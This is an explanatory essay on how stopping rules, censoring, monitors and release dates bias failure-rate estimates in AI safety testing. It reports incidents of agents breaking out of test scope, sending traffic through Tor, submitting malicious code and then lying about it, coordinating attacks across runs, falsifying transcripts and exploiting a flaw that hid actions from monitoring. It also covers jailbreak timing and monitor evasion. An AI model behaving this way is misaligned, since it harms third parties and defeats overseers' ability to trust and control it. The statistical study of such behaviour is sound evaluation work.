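Red-teamers, who are looking for failures, do the opposite of stopping on a warning sign. They drop the attempts that seem unlikely to produce a failure and continue the promising ones. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) automates this for conversations between an auditing model and the model under test. At each of 12 turns, the auditor tries eight continuations, and a program keeps the four that seem most likely to lead to the unwanted behaviour. One version estimates this likelihood from the tested model's internal activity. Across 18 behaviours and three model sizes, peak scores for the unwanted behaviour were roughly 50% higher than in standard audits that used the same number of tokens.

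This is a sensible way to find out whether a behaviour is possible. Jao and Lampinen report the highest score an audit reached and don't present it as a failure rate. But treating the dropped branches as censored and computing a hazard from the surviving ones would bias it in the opposite direction from warning halts. The 1,000 prompts show bias in both directions.

| Stopped after attempt 1 | Runs at attempt 2 | Failures at attempt 2 | Observed hazard | Kaplan–Meier risk by attempt 2 |
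|---|---|---|---|---|
| All surviving fragile prompts | 490 | 9.8 | 0.020 | 12.8% |
| Half of the surviving fragile prompts | 690 | 49.8 | 0.072 | 17.4% |
| None | 890 | 89.8 | 0.101 | 20.0% |
| Half of the surviving robust prompts | 645 | 84.9 | 0.132 | 22.7% |
| All surviving robust prompts | 400 | 80 | 0.200 | 28.8% |

If the tester abandons half of the robust prompts, a forecast of 0.132 gets a better log score than the true value of 0.101. The overestimate can be extreme when risks are strongly correlated. In one cohort in *Practical survival analysis tools for heterogeneous cohorts and informative censoring* (2015), the Kaplan–Meier curve for one group suggested that nobody survived past about the middle of the trial, although almost 50% were still alive at the end.

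Giving up on a prompt doesn't always cause bias. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a feature of Inspect that can skip the remaining repetitions of a test item once its results have been consistent. Dropping every prompt after three refusals is harmless, because it amounts to a cap. Dropping only the prompts that met a flat refusal, and persisting with those that met a hesitant one, is not. (Human testers who give up from boredom or fatigue raise further problems.)

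With agents, it also matters which outcome a run looks unlikely to reach. Several research groups have built monitors that save money by abandoning runs that are unlikely to complete their task. The monitor in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's internal activity during the first six rounds. In a text-based crafting game, its best setting cut generated tokens by 60.2% while aiming to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. If a tester is timing task success, dropping the abandoned runs inflates the success rate, as in the lower half of the table.

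If the tester is timing unsafe acts, a monitor that stops stuck runs to save money could bias the result in either direction. An agent that keeps repeating a useless but harmless command adds many safe steps to the record, so stopping it early makes the system look more dangerous. But an agent that can't finish its task may also start looking for a way around the rules, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. If that pattern is general, the monitor removes the riskiest runs, just as an alarmed operator does, and makes the system look safer. A tester should therefore check whether such a monitor was active before treating early stops as budget stops.

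Some of these systems also restart the abandoned task. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), on coding agents, includes a policy for what to carry over from the aborted run into the retry. Counting a retry that inherits earlier work as a new run starting at step 1 would mix late-stage risks into the hazards for early steps.

### When the halt belongs to the system

One reply is that a monitor's halt should count as a competing event, not as censoring. The tester could then report the cumulative incidence without guessing what the halted runs would have done.

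For the 1,000 prompts with half of the surviving fragile ones halted, the cumulative incidence of failure by attempt 2 is the 159.8 observed failures out of 1,000, or 16.0%. This is correct for a model that will always run under the same monitor, but for the model on its own it is further from the true 20.0% than the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 17.4%. A decomposition by Espuny-Pujol shows that the difference between the two estimates equals the share of runs that the monitor removed (20%) times the hazard observed afterwards (7.2%), or 1.4 points. Kaplan–Meier adds these 1.4 points for the halted prompts, and the cumulative incidence, which treats halting as a competing event, adds nothing. The correct addition for the unmonitored model is 4.0 points.

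So the reply is sound only if the deployed system has the same monitor, threshold and response to an alert as the evaluation. Thresholds are likely to change, because a monitor that is tolerable in a test may annoy users. The halt rule that Park and colleagues built never stopped an ordinary harmless request, but it did stop 46.0% of harmless requests wrapped in the format of an attack. A gentler version reduced that to 12.6% but let more jailbreaks through, raising their success rate from 13.1% to 22.5%. A developer who evaluates a model with the strict version and deploys the same model with the gentler one would understate the jailbreak success rate by more than nine percentage points.

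The halt must also end the danger. An attacker whose request is cut off can send it again, and a company whose agent is halted may restart the task. If someone resubmitted the 200 halted prompts once and the monitor missed them, 40 more would fail and the total would return to 20.0%. A person watching a handful of runs during an evaluation will also probably catch a larger share of warning signs than someone responsible for thousands in deployment.

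A tester can measure the failure rate both with and without the monitor in one campaign by letting the monitor record its alerts without stopping any runs. *Time-To-Inconsistency* in effect did this. In its 140 test conversations, the failure rate for the models alone was 63%. If every first alert had triggered a halt, the rate with the monitor would have been 21 in 140, or 15%. The 63% figure needs no assumption about censoring because every conversation ran until it failed or reached the eight-turn limit, while the 15% figure treats the halts as competing events.

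This design requires an environment in which suspicious runs can safely continue. It is also becoming easier to apply after the fact. According to UK AISI, the October 2026 versions of Inspect can use a run's log to rebuild the steps a monitor would have seen, so a tester can try a monitor on runs that have already finished. If an operator halted the run, however, the log ends at the halt, and a replay cannot show what would have happened next.

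## Campaigns stopped after a failure or a settled estimate

An operator who halts a suspicious run is guessing how that run would have continued. A tester may also end a whole campaign because of results already in hand, such as a first failure or an estimate that looks precise enough. Stopping for this reason usually doesn't harm the log score, but it can badly distort a simple failure rate.

### Stopping at the first failure

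Engineers who test machine parts call it Type I censoring when a test ends after a set time, and Type II when it ends after a set number of failures. A red team that stops after its first successful attack is using Type II censoring with the number set at one.

Suppose a tester runs an agent over and over, each run fails with probability $p$ = 0.01, and the tester stops at the first failure, on run $N$. The obvious estimate of the failure rate is $1/N$. Over many such campaigns it averages

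$$E\!\left[\frac1N\right]=\sum_{n\ge1}\frac1n\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}=0.0465$$

which is more than four times the true rate. About 10% of campaigns stop within the first ten runs and report a rate between 10% and 100%. These alone contribute three-fifths of the average. Campaigns that last 300 runs can't offset them, because a rate can't fall below zero.

The log score doesn't have this problem. A forecaster who puts the probability of failure at $q$ pays $-\log(1-q)$ for each of the $N-1$ clean runs and $-\log q$ for the failure. Since $N$ averages $1/p$, the expected total is

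$$-\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)\log(1-q)-\log q=\frac1p\Big[-(1-p)\log(1-q)-p\log q\Big]$$

The term in square brackets is the ordinary log score for one run, which is lowest at $q=p$. The expected penalty is 5.60 for a forecast of 0.01 and 7.78 for a forecast of 0.0465.

The same argument applies to many other rules, such as stopping at the third failure or after 20 clean runs in a row. Whether run 50 takes place depends only on the first 49 runs. If it does, its chance of failing is still 0.01, so the true forecast still scores best. This is a simple case of the ignorable stopping that Commenges and Gégout-Petit describe, and the argument also holds for agents running in parallel.

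The tester has to add up the penalties, though. If the tester divides each campaign's penalty by its number of runs and then averages across campaigns, the short campaigns again count too much, and the best-scoring forecast is 0.0465. Likewise, a thousand campaigns will have 1,000 failures in about 100,000 runs, which is 1%, but the average of their separate failure rates will be about 4.65%. Dividing by the number of runs doesn't change which forecaster wins within a single campaign.

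A Brier score at a fixed step is more sensitive to the stopping rule. Suppose 20 agents run in parallel with a hazard of 0.01 per step, and the tester stops them all at the end of the first step in which one fails. A campaign gets through step 10 only if no agent failed in the first nine steps, which happens 16% of the time. In those campaigns, on average 1% of runs have failed by step 10, while the true risk is 9.6%. If the tester scores only those campaigns, a forecast of 1% will on average score better than the correct forecast of 9.6%. Weights can correct this across many campaigns but not within one, because all 20 runs stop together.

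### Waiting for more failures

A tester who waits for $r$ failures, with $r$ at least 2, can get an unbiased estimate of the rate from

$$\hat p=\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

The last run is a failure by design, so the formula leaves it out of both counts. To check that this is unbiased, start from the probability that the $r$-th failure comes on run $n$, which is $\binom{n-1}{r-1}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}$. Multiplying the binomial coefficient by $(r-1)/(n-1)$ turns it into $\binom{n-2}{r-2}$, so

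$$E[\hat p]=p\sum_{n\ge r}\binom{n-2}{r-2}p^{\,r-1}(1-p)^{n-r}=p$$

The sum equals 1 because its terms are the probabilities that failure number $r-1$ comes on run $n-1$. For example, if the third failure comes on run 250, the raw proportion is 1.2% and the unbiased estimate is 0.8%.

With $r$ = 1 the formula gives zero whenever the first run is clean. The only unbiased estimate in that case is 100% if the first run fails and 0% otherwise, which is useless. The raw proportion improves quickly as $r$ grows:

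| Failures before stopping | Average number of runs | Average raw proportion when the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.65% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.93% |
| 5 | 500 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.11% |

A single failure gives little information about the failure rate, even with the bias removed. If the first failure comes on run 100, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.025% to 3.7%. If the tenth comes on run 1,000, the interval is 0.5% to 1.7%. Forecast comparisons are just as noisy. When campaigns stop at the first failure, a forecaster who says 2% outscores one who correctly says 1% in half of them. The correct forecaster has the better average score only because their losses are small and their wins can be large.

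### A halt three days late

UK AISI ended a campaign after a failure in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was testing seven models on two simulated networks, where an agent had to solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert.

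They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
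| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

A survival analysis would count only each run's first unsanctioned action, which gives ten failures in 122 runs, or 8.2%. Counting all 19 actions would nearly double the rate. The 8.2% is a share of runs, not a risk over a known length of time. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a security company's summary of the institute's technical report, explains that a run normally continued until the agent solved the challenge or used up its budget. The halt on 28 July was a third way for a run to end. Any run it cut short might have failed later, so the share would probably have been higher if every run had ended normally.

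The campaign in effect stopped when somebody noticed a problem, not at its first failure or at any planned number of failures. UK AISI dates the unsanctioned behaviour to between 25 and 28 July, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* says it began on the 26th. Either way, agents had been acting outside the test for two or three days before anyone at the institute noticed. General network security monitoring caught them by reacting to Tor traffic, and it was not designed to follow the evaluation.

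The delay alone doesn't bias the log score. Suppose again that each run fails with probability 0.01, but the tester notices the first failure only after 50 more runs.

| What the tester does | Expected runs | Expected failures counted | Best-scoring single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first failure | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Stops 50 runs later and reviews every run | 150 | 1.5 | 1% |
| Stops 50 runs later and counts only the failure noticed | 150 | 1 | 0.67% |

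The decision to stop still depends only on the past, so a full review restores the correct answer. Without one, the tester counts failed runs as clean. UK AISI reviewed every run, which according to Pignati meant reading more than 212,000 messages. It has also rescanned about 40,000 samples from earlier evaluations for anything similar it had missed.

The review also has to date each failure to the step where it happened. Willison (2026) reproduces the technical report's timeline of the worst run. In the 34.5 hours it covers, the agent opened its malicious code proposal, and an outsider publicly warned that the code contained malware. The agent then denied this and used a second account to vouch for the code. A tester who dated this failure by the security alert could credit the model with many hours of safe running after the attack had begun. Delays can be much longer. The AI Incident Database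 lists a Washington Post article reporting that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks what a group of its models had done during security tests in spring 2026.

### Runs that affect one another

The argument for the log score assumes that an earlier failure doesn't change the next run's risk, which was probably untrue in UK AISI's campaign. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Pignati adds that an agent published its own access token, which agents in other runs picked up, sometimes believing they had found a competitor.

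In this kind of campaign, stopping late distorts the forecast more. If the risk in the example rises from 1% to 5% after the first failure, because that failure leaves something behind for later agents to use, the 50 extra runs will have 2.5 failures on average. With the first failure, that makes 3.5 in 150 runs, so the best-scoring single forecast is 2.3%. This falls between the 1% risk of an agent working alone and the 5% risk of one that finds another's accounts, and it depends on how long the tester took to notice the first failure.

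One remedy is to let the forecast depend on what has happened so far. If the chance of failure is 1% before the first failure and 5% after it, a forecaster who gives those figures has the best expected log score. But this requires knowing which runs could have been affected, and when. A cleaner remedy is to isolate the runs properly and delete whatever they leave behind.

Runs can also fail together because they share a cause. In some runs, UK AISI had misconfigured the task prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. A shared cause like this is easier to handle, because the tester can look up which runs had the faulty prompt and estimate their risk separately. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every failure, since some agents with correct instructions also broke the rules.

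METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that runs can influence each other. It examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but they all installed software through the same package repository. Some noticed traces of the others there and began leaving messages in its cache. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, to gather information for the group.

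The failures of these 700 agents are not independent. A tester might learn a good deal from them about how often an agent will join an attack that is already under way, but they amount to only one observation of how often a campaign this size will produce such an attack. Treating them as independent would give a very narrow confidence interval for a rate that might be completely different in the next campaign.

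Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, the day after activity on the board peaked, and METR doesn't know why. A large part of two batches stopped at the same moment, although the batches had started at different times. That suggests an outside cause, because a limit on each run's length would have stopped them at different times. If someone at OpenAI halted them in response to the attack, the stop was a reaction to the runs' behaviour, but it isn't clear from METR's account whether that happened. Even a complete review of the transcripts may date a failure wrongly or miss it, because in roughly 7% of those METR evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one it ran. The falsifications METR found were small.

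Dependence between runs is a risk in simpler tests too. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, samples the same prompts repeatedly and treats each answer as an independent trial, but acknowledges that this is an approximation. Answers may be correlated because of shared model state or temporary server conditions, in which case the estimates would understate the uncertainty. For Mythos 5, nine failures in 43 runs give a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs are independent. Given the shared accounts and faulty prompts, the correct interval is wider, but the published counts alone don't show by how much.

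### Stopping when the estimate looks precise

Testers often repeat every item in a benchmark the same number of times, even after the results have settled. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, software that ends such tests early. It works with Inspect and repeatedly calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given the results and prior assumptions. Optstop stops testing when the interval becomes narrower than a chosen threshold, such as 5 percentage points. It applies this rule to single items and to whole groups, such as one model on one task. As a fallback, it also stops when more data barely narrow the interval.

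Pilditch tested this in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. The software ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped, so the full and shortened results came from the same answers. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

Those results concern average performance. Rare failures are harder to measure because a long run of safe answers produces a narrow interval near zero, and the test may stop before the first failure has had a reasonable chance to appear. In a simple version of the rule, where all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 points after 81 clean runs. (The model in optstop is more elaborate.) A system that fails 1% of the time has a 44% chance of getting that far without a failure.

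For this reason, optstop is more cautious when the estimated success rate is below 1%. "Success" here means producing the behaviour under test, which in a safety evaluation may be the unsafe one. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. In the simple version, which takes the observed share of zero as the estimate, the tester then needs 416 clean runs. A system with a 1% failure rate has only a 1.5% chance of passing, but one with a 0.1% failure rate still passes 66% of the time. Pilditch's nine main settings did not trigger this safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but a separate analysis covers it.

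The safeguard works only if the tester records an unsafe answer as 1 and a safe answer as 0. If the coding is reversed, a model that fails one time in 200 has a score of 99.5%, and optstop does not apply the safeguard.

Stopping item by item also changes the mix of answers. Suppose half of the prompts never produce an unsafe answer and half do so 20% of the time, so the true average is 10%. The tester drops a prompt if its first five answers are all safe, and otherwise collects ten. Dividing all unsafe answers by all answers gives about 12.5%, because the risky prompts get more attempts. Averaging the rates of the individual prompts gives about 8.4%, because about a third of the risky prompts start with five safe answers and are recorded as 0%. The group-level model in optstop shares information between prompts, which should reduce the second error because a few safe answers no longer give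 a prompt an estimated rate of zero.

Pilditch states two conditions for using the method. The observations within a group must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and the items must come in random order. Inspect can shuffle the items but doesn't by default. If the easy items come first, the estimate may settle before the hard ones affect it. Agents that reuse accounts from earlier runs violate exchangeability, and shuffling the tasks doesn't help, because later agents still find what earlier ones left behind.

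### Intervals that hold whenever the tester stops

An ordinary 95% confidence interval covers the true value 95% of the time only if the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. A tester who checks after each batch, and stops when the interval excludes an unwelcome value, has several chances to exclude that value by chance even if it is true. With ten evenly spaced checks on normally distributed data, a nominal 5% error rate becomes about 19%.

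Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each observation, with

$$P(\text{the true rate is outside } C_t \text{ for some } t)\le\alpha$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate, however long the test goes on. The tester can therefore check the interval after every run and stop at any time.

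The construction uses an imaginary gambler for each candidate failure rate. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each result in turn, at odds that would be fair if that rate were correct. Because fair bets have no expected profit, the gambler would then have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the tester rejects that rate. The rates not yet rejected form the confidence sequence.

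To test whether the failure rate is 1%, the gambler could stake everything on each run being clean. Every clean run multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so it passes 20 dollars after 299 clean runs. Kaur's calculation gives the same number for a sample size fixed in advance, but here one failure bankrupts the gambler and the test can never recover. A safer gambler divides the dollar evenly among strategies suited to every possible failure rate. The test can then continue after a failure, but rejecting 1% takes 984 runs if all are clean and 1,262 if one fails.

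A cruder method can be far more expensive. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, samples one prompt repeatedly until the evidence shows that its rate of invalid answers is above or below an acceptable limit, or the budget runs out. With $\hat R_n$ as the observed rate after $n$ answers, the upper bound on the true rate is

$$\hat R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

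where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. At $\delta$ = 0.05, this takes about 32,300 clean answers to show that the rate is below 1%. The bound is so loose for rare failures because its margin is the same whether the observed rate is zero or one half, although results vary much less near zero. (At a true rate of exactly one half, the margin shrinks slightly too fast to hold forever.)

Hsu and Shekhar choose questions adaptively, using earlier models' records to predict which questions will be most informative. Poor predictions widen the intervals but don't invalidate them, as long as every question always has some chance of being asked. On some of their synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random did as well as or better than the adaptive rules. Their intervals are for the average over a fixed set of questions, so they don't apply to prompts outside that set.

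A credible interval from optstop contains the true rate 97% of the time, even with early stopping, if the model is right and true rates are distributed as its prior assumes. A confidence sequence has its stated coverage for every true rate, so it better protects a tester who worries about one unusually dangerous system. Neither method removes the bias from the raw proportion (failures divided by runs), so a tester who reports that proportion next to a valid interval may still publish a misleading headline figure.

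Confidence sequences also rely on assumptions about the runs. Hsu and Shekhar assume that answers to different questions are independent, and Mohandas assumes the same of repeated answers to one prompt. Agents that share a message board break that assumption, as does a judge whose standards change halfway through if the tester treats the rate as constant.

Because the guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, the tester can end the campaign for any reason, even a hunch. The reason for halting an individual run still matters. If the alert operator described earlier were halting runs, the intervals would converge on a failure rate that is too low, and more runs would narrow them without correcting the error.

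## Testing ended by release dates, lost access or testers giving up

A release date can stop a run even if no one has checked how it was going. As in a medical study that closes on a fixed date, this does not bias the results if the order in which subjects start is unrelated to their risk. In AI testing the order may be related to risk, because the tester chooses it, whereas patients join a study when they happen to fall ill.

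### A fixed date and the order of the queue

Suppose a tester has ten days before a release to run 1,000 agent evaluations. The tester starts a batch of 100 runs each morning, every run takes two steps a day, and the tester stops all runs on the tenth evening. This schedule allows 20 steps for runs in the first batch and two for runs in the last. Half of the tasks are easy, with a failure hazard of 0.01 per step, and half are hard, with a hazard of 0.03. No run completes its task before the shutdown. If every run were allowed 20 steps, 31.9% would fail.

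| Order of the queue | Longest easy run | Longest hard run | Kaplan–Meier risk by step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 steps | 20 steps | 31.9% |
| Easy tasks first | 20 steps | 10 steps | 23.6% |
| Hard tasks first | 10 steps | 20 steps | 41.3% |

When the easy tasks come first, hard runs start dropping out after step 2 and none gets past step 10, so the estimate for later steps comes only from the easy runs.

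Testers often have good reasons to leave hard tasks until last. Hard tasks cost more and take longer to set up, and running a few quick tasks first is an inexpensive way to find bugs in the test software. Testers can get these benefits by running a small trial batch first, then running the remaining tasks in random order.

Shuffling doesn't help if the hard tasks are also slow. If hard runs took only one step a day, none could get past step 10 by the release date, whatever the order. The release date then limits runs in days while survival is measured in steps, which causes the same problem as a token cap when survival is measured in turns. Shuffling also doesn't help if the test changes over the ten days. Testers who learn as they go will attack the later runs more skilfully. Those runs are observed for the shortest time, so the estimates for late steps come mostly from the earlier, less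 skilful attacks.

Testers also have to keep unfinished runs in the analysis. With a shuffled queue, about 188 runs will have failed by the tenth evening, 68 will have completed 20 steps without failing, and 744 will still be going. A tester who leaves out the unfinished runs gets a failure rate of 73%, because failed runs end sooner than clean ones. Counting the unfinished runs as safe gives 19%.

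### Dates that move with the results

Companies also move release dates because of what testing finds. In a simple case, each run has a 1% chance of failing and the company plans two weeks of testing with 100 runs a week. If the first week has no failures, which happens 36.6% of the time, the company brings the release forward and skips the second week. The average measured failure rate across such campaigns is 0.82%. If the company instead stops after a first week with any failures and runs the second week only when the first has none, the average is 1.18%.

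The log score works under both rules if the tester adds up the penalties, just as it does when testing stops at the first failure. With the early release, campaigns average 1.63 failures and 163 runs, which is still a rate of 1%.

The decision may also rest on impressions that nobody wrote down. A tester might mention that the transcripts made her uneasy, and a manager might add a week of testing because of it. If there is only one model and its runs are independent, even this does no harm, because next week's runs carry the same 1% risk whatever anybody felt about last week's. (Halting runs that are still going because they look bad is a different matter, since that is a stop on a warning sign.)

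Testers' impressions of a model's safety cause bias when one forecast covers several models. Suppose half of a company's models fail in 0.5% of runs and half in 1.5%, and the testers can sense which models are safer. If they stop after 100 runs on models that seem safe and continue to 300 on the others, the pooled failure rate is 1.25%, and a forecast of 1.25% gets a better log score than the true average of 1%. If they instead abandon the worrying models after 100 runs and continue to 300 on the others, the pooled rate is 0.75%. Asking testers to rate their concern each week, before anyone discusses when testing will end, would at least record their impressions in the data.

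Outsiders may know little about release decisions, as a recent case shows. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay prompted by concerns from OpenAI's researchers, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour.

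That explanation is compatible with a measured failure rate above some threshold, general unease among the researchers, or both. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford asked for a way to determine how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. If developers publish detailed results only for the models they release, anyone who scores forecasts on published results is scoring them on models that passed.

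OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also depended on what its agents did. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the first to July, after the attack on Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) covered a pause in August. Accounts differ on what caused the next, in late September. AsiaOne says it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, and it expects to pause again as other issues emerge.

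These were halts in development, and none of the accounts identifies an evaluation that a pause cut short. However, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused evaluation as well as training. The tester should treat any run in progress at the start of such a pause as censored at that point and not resume it. An agent without internet access can't fail in the ways that an agent with it can, so the steps after the pause would belong to a different test.

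### Losing access to the model

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only for as long as the developer lets them. If they agree on two weeks of access, testing ends on a fixed date, which is harmless if the queue is in random order. It would be a problem if the developer could withdraw access after hearing about early results, because the length of testing would then depend on how badly the model was doing.

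An evaluator may also get no access at all. UK AISI has typically tested models before release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to hold back Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. All three models launched on 22 September 2026.

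No survival method can use a model with no observed steps. If the official is right, the data are missing for reasons unrelated to any particular model's risk, so the average over the models that UK AISI does test needn't be biased. But it would describe older models, and a trend through them might not hold for the newest. A developer that withheld only the models it was worried about would distort the results more, because the models left to test would be safer than the ones in use.

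### A patched model is a new subject

Developers often change a model while somebody is testing it. Suppose a model fails with probability 0.05 at each conversation turn, and after turn 10 the developer installs a patch that lowers this to 0.01. If the tester continues the surviving conversations on the new version and treats each as a single run, the estimated risk of failure by turn 20 is 45.9%. The risk by turn 20 is 64.2% for the old version alone and 18.2% for the new version alone. The 45.9% estimate applies to a system that switches versions halfway through a conversation, and nobody plans to use such a system.

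If a developer patches the model during testing, the tester should censor the old version's runs when the patch arrives and start the new version's runs from turn 1. The censoring is harmless if the timing of the patch was unrelated to the conversations in progress, but not if the developer rushed it out because those conversations were starting to go wrong.

Fresh runs are also necessary because the prompts that haven't yet failed aren't a representative sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, half fragile and half robust, 11% fail on the first attempt. By the eleventh, most of the fragile prompts have already failed, and the hazard among the rest is 4.1%. A patch that did nothing would therefore appear to cut the risk by more than half if it were installed after attempt 10.

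The time between versions can be short. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI, a US government institute, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and exploited them in about half of its attempts. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. UK AISI and CAISI also attacked successive versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the filters in response to what they found. A failure rate pooled over all those versions wouldn't apply to any one of them.

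In their own documents, developers treat an updated model as needing a new assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety document for an update released about two weeks after the two models launched. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November and includes its own change log.

Evaluators face a related problem when the model they test differs from the public version. The AI Security Institute sometimes tests a pre-release version or one with different safeguards from the public version, according to the appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later version than the original. Results from such tests may still be informative about the released model, but evaluators have to argue separately that the versions are similar enough, because assumptions about censoring don't establish that.

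A patch may also fail. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but according to BNN Bloomberg the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

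### Restarting until a campaign is clean

If a patched model is a new subject, a developer can fairly argue that the old version's failures no longer count. The same argument can excuse throwing away every campaign that goes badly. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.01, a campaign has 300 runs, and after each campaign with a failure the developer installs a patch and starts again. The patches do nothing. The chance that one campaign is clean is

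$$0.99^{300}=0.049$$

and the chance that at least one of ten is clean is

$$1-(1-0.049)^{10}=0.395$$

So a developer willing to run up to ten campaigns has a 39.5% chance of getting one without failures to publish. Readers who see only that campaign would use the usual upper limit for a test without failures and put the failure rate below about 1%. But ten full campaigns would have about 30 failures in 3,000 runs.

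The restarts require fewer runs if the developer abandons each campaign at its first failure. Reaching 300 clean runs in a row then takes about 1,940 runs on average, including about 19 failures.

No survival score can correct for the discarded runs, because they aren't censored. Their failures happened and the developer left them out. A forecast of zero gets the best log score on the published campaign. If the developer publishes everything, the best single forecast is again 1%. Weighting can't help either, because the published data contain no failed campaign to weight more heavily.

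Patches do sometimes work, and then pooling the old failures with the new runs would be unfair to the developer. A clean campaign is some evidence that the patch worked. If a working patch lowers the failure probability to 0.001, a campaign on the patched model is clean 74.1% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a useless patch, so a clean result is about 15 times as likely if the patch worked. Someone who gave the patch a 50% chance of working beforehand should now be 94% confident in it. But if eight earlier patches had failed, 50% would be too optimistic. The same clean campaign would raise a starting confidence of 5% only to 44%.

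A developer should report how many testing campaigns it ran, how many runs and failures each had, and what it changed between campaigns. The report should include campaigns that tested a different version of the model. Their failures may not count toward the new model's failure rate, but they are the best evidence of how often this developer's patches work.

### How long it takes an expert to break a model

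When people do the attacking, evaluators usually measure time in the attackers' working hours. The best-known figures come from the AI Security Institute, whose red team looks for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. The team compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert took about 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over seven hours to break the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

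The institute measured the time and effort an expert red-teamer needed to find an attack with a high success rate. The expert found and applied an already public vulnerability to the earlier system, but the team had to develop a new attack for the later one. The 10 minutes recorded for the earlier system therefore leave out the hours other people had spent discovering that vulnerability. The later system may well be much harder to break, but part of the difference is that nobody had yet published an attack that worked on it.

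Davies, who leads the red team, calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric" in the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* and says the institute is working on better ones. Davies's other figures show that the time varies with the model and the type of request. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The institute doesn't name the two systems behind the 40-fold figure, so some of the change may reflect a difference between companies instead of progress over six months. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, but that was a different kind of request, so the figure doesn't continue the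 same series.

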